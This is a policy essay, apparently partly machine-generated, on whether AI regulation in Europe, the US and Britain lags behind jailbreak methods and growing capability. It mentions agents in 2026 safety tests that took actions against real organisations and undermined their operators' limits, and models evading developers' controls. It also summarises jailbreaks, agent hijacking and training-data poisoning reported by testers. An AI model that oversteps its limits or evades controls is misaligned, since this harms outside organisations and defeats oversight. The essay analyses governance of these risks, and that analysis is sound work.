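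In Europe, Article 55 requires the company to reduce the risk. If it has signed the Code, it must also decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it would struggle to defend a release when it knows its safeguards can be defeated in five hours. But the AI Office might not hear about the jailbreak that week, because nobody has been harmed and the finding is therefore probably not a serious incident that the company must report at once. The Office would normally learn of it from the safety report that signatories submit around the time of release.

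Even if the Office did hear in time, a full evaluation under Article 92 would be too slow, because the Office would have to consult the AI Board, obtain access and then test the model. A fine would take even longer. The Commission's one realistic legal tool is an interim order to keep the model off the market, which would require it to show urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. Deciding to release the model without dealing with the jailbreak could be an infringement, though the jailbreak alone isn't. The company might answer that the Act doesn't yet apply to an unreleased model. But a company that expected to sell in Europe for years would probably rather wait ten days than start that argument.

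In California, the outcome would depend on the company's own framework. If the company promised there not to release a model whose safeguards fail in this way, releasing it would be a violation. The maximum penalty of $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, so damage to its reputation would be a stronger deterrent. If the company made no such promise, it could release the model, provided its published summary didn't mislead anyone about the risk. The finding isn't a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, because that term covers actual harm and certain kinds of deception by a model, not a flaw that testers discover. The result would be much the same under New York's law. In Illinois, an auditor might examine the decision months later.

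In Britain, the tester might well be AISI. Its staff would probably show the company the jailbreak the same day, help the engineers understand it and test any partial repair before the weekend. This is the quickest way to a repair in any of the three systems, and it may be enough if the company cooperates. AISI could also tell ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre. If the company decided to release the model anyway, ministers could object in private or in public, and AISI could publish its findings if its agreement allowed that, but neither could stop the release.

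Of these authorities, only the Commission has a clear way to block the model before Monday, but it probably won't know about the flaw. AISI has no general duty to tell the Commission what it finds, and a company that had shared an unreleased model in confidence might object if it did. AISI and the Commission could agree in advance that AISI will pass on any serious unrepaired flaw in a model due for release in Europe. Companies would then have to accept that a voluntary AISI test could lead to a binding order from the Commission, and some might give AISI less access as a result.

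## The argument that governance lags behind attack methods

By the time an auditor in Illinois looked at that release decision, the company would probably have blocked the jailbreak, and attackers would probably have found others. Many people see this as a general problem with governing AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, warns that the most capable models are "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said a month earlier that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems.

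Applied to red-teaming, the argument has three premises:

1. New attacks appear faster than governments revise their tests, guidance and laws.
2. A test result holds only against the attacks that the testers tried.
3. Officials and companies make decisions using results that are already out of date.

The conclusion is that governance decisions rely on outdated evidence. The first two premises explain why test results go out of date, but the conclusion depends on the third. If testers attacked a model again just before every decision about it, the evidence would be current even if new attacks appeared daily.

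### How quickly rules and attacks change

Governments certainly produce and revise their documents slowly.

| Rule or guidance | Steps | Time from first to last step |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Editions in January 2024 and March 2025 | 14 months |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | In force August 2024, duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 24 months |
| US guidance on incidents in AI training and testing | Recommended July 2025, issued October 2026 | 15 months |
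| International Network's guidance on testing | Network founded in 2024, first guidance July 2026 | At least 18 months |

The third row shows that incidents can occur while guidance is still being prepared. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for guidance on AI incidents in July 2025, and NIST held a workshop on it in May 2026. That July, agents in AISI's and OpenAI's tests took action against real organisations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the three agencies then issued ten voluntary practices for cases where an agent undermines its operators' limits without being told to. Other rules have yet to take effect, such as Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028.

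New attacks take hours or weeks to develop. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and participants in Gray Swan's three-week competition made 8,648 successful attempts to hijack agents. In October 2025 AISI reported, based on work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that corrupting a model through its training data may be easier than researchers had believed. In February 2026, two months after crediting companies with stronger layers of protection, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

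The first premise is therefore true of guidance and laws if it means only that they change more slowly than attacks. But a document can stay useful without changing. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, so a new way of tricking the bookshop's assistant into naming the murderer is still prompt injection, and the March 2025 edition covers it. The finding about training data didn't require a new edition either, because the taxonomy already included attacks on training. The finding changed researchers' estimate of how hard such attacks are, which the taxonomy doesn't measure.

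The taxonomy was a poor guide to AISI's July incident only because it leaves out failures that involve no attacker. In that case, the guidance had fallen behind the models' own behaviour rather than new attack methods.

The claim that governance lags behind attack methods is weakest for testing. A red team can try a new attack the day it learns of it, and government testers invented some of the best-known attacks, including the one that raised an agent's hijacking rate from 11 to 81 per cent. But nobody has a full record of attacks, and criminals have little reason to publish theirs, so testers may be further behind than they appear from the known dates.

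In Britain, the main problem is that rules are missing rather than outdated, so revising them faster wouldn't solve it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models or halt their deployment.

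### Which results go out of date

The second premise is right that when testers fail to break a model's safeguards, the result provides little evidence about attacks they didn't try. But a successful attack remains good evidence that the safeguards can be broken until the developer changes the model or its safeguards, however many new attacks appear.

New jailbreaks also matter less for capability results, because testers have already removed as many safeguards as they can. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and no later jailbreak can make that finding obsolete. Evidence that a model is dangerous tends to last longer than evidence that it is safe, because a low capability score can go out of date if somebody runs the same model with a larger computing budget or a better scaffold.

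A good result from a safeguard test could be out of date within months. Suppose attackers find a way past a model's safeguards at random times, once every six months on average, and each round of testing finds and repairs whatever flaws they are using. The chance that the safeguards are still intact *t* months after a test is then *e*^(−*t*/6), which is 85 per cent after one month and 14 per cent after twelve.

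The share of the time that the safeguards hold depends on the interval between tests. If it is *T* months, the average is

(6/*T*)(1 − *e*^(−*T*/6)).

With annual tests, the safeguards would be intact 43 per cent of the time, and with monthly tests 92 per cent. The six-month figure is invented, and real testers would miss some flaws. But the example shows that annual testing may give little protection against attackers who need only a few months to find a new method.

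### How old the evidence is when somebody uses it

Release decisions often rest on recent evidence, which may be only days old, because AISI and CAISI test many models shortly before release, when the company can still fix a flaw or delay the release. A larger risk than outdated results is that the tested version differs from the released one, as it did in AISI's testing of GPT-5.5.

Policy decisions are more likely to rest on old results, as AISI's estimates of progress in cyber ability show. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology repeated the figure in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement of AISI's trends report. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months, but AISI didn't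 publish it until May. By then two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had gone well beyond what either estimate implied.

For about three months, readers of AISI's public reports had an older figure than its staff did. Careful readers had some warning, because the trends report had called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in the department's announcement that AISI was building the ability "to understand these systems as they evolve, not after the fact". That may be fair for people inside the government, who can hear of a result before it is published, but it is less true for a hospital or bank that depends on published results.

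Some bad decisions are not caused by outdated evidence. In the example of the jailbreak found a week before release, the tester's result was recent, and more frequent testing would not have helped. The danger was that the Commission wouldn't learn of the result and that British ministers couldn't act on it.

So the third premise is mostly false for release decisions, as long as the company cooperates with testers and doesn't change the model afterwards. It is much closer to the truth for periodic audits, legislation and advice to the public.

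### Growth in capability is a separate problem

People who make the lag argument often confuse improvements in attack methods with growth in capability. Attack methods improve when somebody finds a better way past an existing model's safeguards, while capability grows when developers build models that can do more.

On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The danger came from the models' capability to find flaws, whether or not anyone had bypassed their safeguards.

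A more capable model may also be better at searching for jailbreaks, but new jailbreaks and new capabilities call for different responses. A developer can often block a new jailbreak on a model it hosts, while defending against a new capability may require changes to software, networks or laboratories unconnected to the developer.

AISI's two doubling times show how much capability could grow between tests. If the length of task the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

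| Time since the test | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.09 times | 1.16 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's best model can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A year later, the company's best model would manage tasks of about 45 minutes at the slower rate of improvement and 94 minutes at the faster one. After a 30-day review like the one in President Trump's executive order, it would manage tasks of only 18 or 19 minutes, even at the faster rate.

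Delay therefore matters little at one month but a lot at a year. The auditor would have to retest every 2.7 months to keep growth between tests below 50 per cent at the faster rate.

These figures assume that growth is exponential and will continue at the same rate, but AISI describes its curve as an imperfect model of past results, not a prediction. The curve is also based on few models. Leaving out any one of them moves the faster doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would give an annual factor between 5.3 and 7.6. METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to AISI's figure. AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, so an annual factor of 5.9 may be too low for 2026.

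Capability also grows in steps. A company's best model may stay the same for three months and then improve with a new release, so the factor of 1.16 for a 30-day window is an average over many windows. In any particular month, the actual factor could be 1 or 2.

The curve shows the best model available at each date, so a sixfold rise in capability doesn't mean that an audited model has itself become more capable. The audit is still a fair description of that model, but it no longer describes the company well once customers have moved to the model's successor.

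Task length doesn't measure harm, so a model that can complete tasks six times as long won't necessarily cause six times as much damage. The task lengths in this example would also be longer if AISI allowed a larger computing budget.

### Better safeguards and more flexible rules

Defenders have improved too. AISI's figure for the expert time needed to break safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. If that were a trend, the time needed would be doubling about every five weeks, much faster than cyber ability. The comparison covers only two systems, but it is evidence against the idea that attackers are always pulling ahead.

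Better safeguards don't solve the problem of stale results, though, because seven hours is much shorter than the time between tests. For a reassuring result to stay valid for a month, the safeguards would have to withstand roughly 160 hours of attack by one expert working full time, and far more by ten experts working separately.

Lawmakers can avoid some of the delay by writing laws that require outcomes. If the town banned 50 tricks for getting the bookshop's assistant to reveal endings, it would have to revise the ban when a customer found another. A rule that the assistant must not reveal endings would already cover the new trick. The EU's requirement for "state of the art" testing works in a similar way, and the British committee suggests a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

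Voluntary promises can be flexible too. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the four commitments that AI companies made with the White House because they can adapt as the technology changes. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break such public promises. But it also criticizes the commitments for leaving companies unsure when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. Leaving such questions open is part of the reason vague rules need fewer revisions.

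Someone also has to check whether the company has met a duty written as an outcome. The bookshop's owner might say that she did everything reasonable to protect the endings. To judge that, an inspector would need to know what current attacks look like, and last year's list might not help. Outcome duties answer the first premise as it applies to laws, but they make up-to-date tests more important.

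Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had evaded its developer's controls. Congress wouldn't have to update the damage and casualty thresholds whenever attack methods changed. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the risk was imminent, and old test results would be weak evidence of that.

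Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, raises a related objection in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. He says that governments can't block models above a capability threshold until they have good ways to measure capability, and that Amodei concedes these are still in development. The objection is sound for precise thresholds but weaker for extreme cases, since AISI could see that a model which takes over a simulated company network by itself is dangerous without having a perfect measure of capability.

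### Buying time to adapt

A slow government can still reduce the harm from a dangerous AI capability if it gets enough warning. Such a capability usually appears first in a few closed models and becomes widely available later. Some writers on AI policy call the time between the two an "adaptation buffer". In that time, defenders can repair software, strengthen networks or prepare to detect disease outbreaks. These measures can succeed even if the capability spreads, as long as it does much less damage.

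The buffer is more useful the faster defenders work. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time the British government takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to 8. In a four-month buffer, a government could complete two rounds of repairs at 50 days each or 15 rounds at 8 days each, assuming that finding the weaknesses takes no time. British officials also used frontier AI in a series of internal hackathons to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, and then had them repaired.

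When the warning is too short, defenders may have to take a website offline, as in the PHP shutdown. This protects the site, but its users lose the service. The British committee also warns that finding flaws with AI protects essential services only if their operators know which systems are affected and can install the repairs. A hospital with old equipment and no proper list of its software would gain little from four extra months.

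The buffer is probably less useful against biological misuse. Four months might be enough to protect a payment system but far too short to prepare for a new pathogen. Britain announced £100 million in October for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats, but building a laboratory takes far longer than installing a software repair.

### Open-weight models shorten the buffer

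Open-weight models largely determine how long defenders have to prepare for cyberattacks. By July 2026, the leading open-weight models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months on AISI's cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The midpoint of that range fell from 8 months to 5.5, which cut defenders' time by almost a third.

Once an open-weight model has a capability, the safeguards on closed models no longer keep that capability from criminals. Nobody can patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

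Open-weight models also lag closed models by less than an annual audit cycle. If a closed model gained a dangerous capability just after an audit, an open-weight model would probably have it before the next one. The auditor could then report accurately on the closed model's safeguards even though anyone who wanted the capability could get it from the open-weight model.

The buffer could be somewhat longer than 4 to 7 months, because criminals need time to learn how to use a new open-weight model and a large model needs expensive computers. Governments can also start earlier if they test closed models before release, and a 30-day head start would lengthen the buffer to between 5 and 8 months. AISI's figures apply only to cyber tasks, but its trends report cited outside data that put the more general gap at 4 to 8 months in late 2025.

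Defenders who can use the best closed models still have an advantage after the buffer ends, because those models keep improving. If AISI's 4.7-month doubling time applied to both closed and open-weight models, a lead of 4 to 7 months would mean that closed models could complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models could. This advantage matters less when an attacker needs just one success and the open-weight model is already good enough.

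Developers can build some protection into a model before releasing it. In October 2026 AISI tested whether leaving harmful material out of the training data would protect open-weight protein models. The method worked and had little effect on anything else, but further training may undo it. It is still promising because retraining a model takes more work than removing a filter.

Open-weight models best support the claim that governments act too late, though stale evidence isn't the main reason. Governments can't recall a model after its release, even with test results from the same morning. Working faster before the release wouldn't remove the limits on the British government's authority either, because, as the committee points out, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, open and closed, beyond the reach of British law.

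### Which remedies address which premise

Retesting after release mainly addresses the second premise, because each round includes attacks that testers didn't know about in the last. It also keeps the evidence recent. The main drawback is cost, but much of the work can be automated. AISI has published a tool called optstop, which continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise. Such savings would make a monthly check more realistic. Britain's October budget plans also included an extra £120 million for AISI, which could pay for more frequent tests.

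Retesting at fixed intervals can still come at the wrong time, since new models and jailbreaks appear irregularly. Companies or regulators could instead agree to retest after certain events, such as the release of a new version of the model, the discovery of a jailbreak that works on a similar system, or a decision to give an agent internet access. Such a rule might have led AISI to reconsider open internet access before the July incident.

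Event triggers address the third premise if someone notices and reports the event. Narayan said in October that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including on the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Near misses would make good triggers because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. But companies may have strong reasons not to report them, so the rule's value will depend on which companies it covers and how well the government enforces it.

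Anthropic's draft bill would require independent evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment, but they would assess each company only periodically. If assessments took place every six months, a danger that arose at a random time would exist for three months on average before the next one began. Shortening the reporting deadline to 24 hours would barely reduce this delay, while a rule that a major new model triggers an assessment could reduce it by months.

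With standing access, testers can examine new models without negotiating each time. This also addresses the third premise, because testers who have to wait for access produce results later. AISI's experience in the autumn of 2026 shows the risk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its way of working, which centres on seeing the most advanced models before release, has been under threat.

The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI published a letter in September saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Press reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Infosecurity Magazine reports as fact that the Trump administration had blocked foreign testers' access, but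 British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The interruption seems to have been short. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would have grown by only about 25 per cent on average during even a six-week delay. But Narayan conceded that a country which relies on other people's technology can't take any arrangement for granted. A British law could require a reluctant company to provide access, but, like the EU's, it could conflict with American restrictions.

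Embedded evaluators would have the most continuous access. Business Standard reports that Amodei, in the second part of his essay, suggested that they could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations, and that lawmakers could use bank supervision as a model. Being inside the company matters because evaluators who see only finished models would learn too late of risks that arise before release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that an advanced model may do harm at that stage if insiders misuse it, someone steals it or it takes harmful actions by itself.

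Disclosure channels address the first two premises. If an outsider who finds a jailbreak can report it safely and have it passed to every affected company, testers can add the attack to their tests within days. This shortens the delay between an attack appearing and being tested, and widens the range of attacks that testers try. Few companies offered a proper channel in August 2026, so better ones could bring a large improvement at low cost. Disclosure channels don't help with attackers who keep their methods secret.

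AISI's October proposals on best practice mainly address the first premise. AISI wants to work with developers and others to establish technical practices that could later inform formal standards. This order makes sense when speed matters, because companies can adopt a useful practice long before a standards body agrees on its wording. AISI also puts particular emphasis on risks that emerge during development, where the July incidents had shown existing practices to be weak.

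AISI isn't asking for a power to impose these practices, so its proposals can speed up only the companies that choose to follow them. A company in a hurry can also ignore the American guidance on incidents, which recommends confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. The British committee argues that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or any action when a company disagrees with public testers about safety. It wants legislation to fill these gaps, but accepts that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep pace with the technology. Parliament could do both by setting the duties and the right of access in law and letting AISI update the tests.
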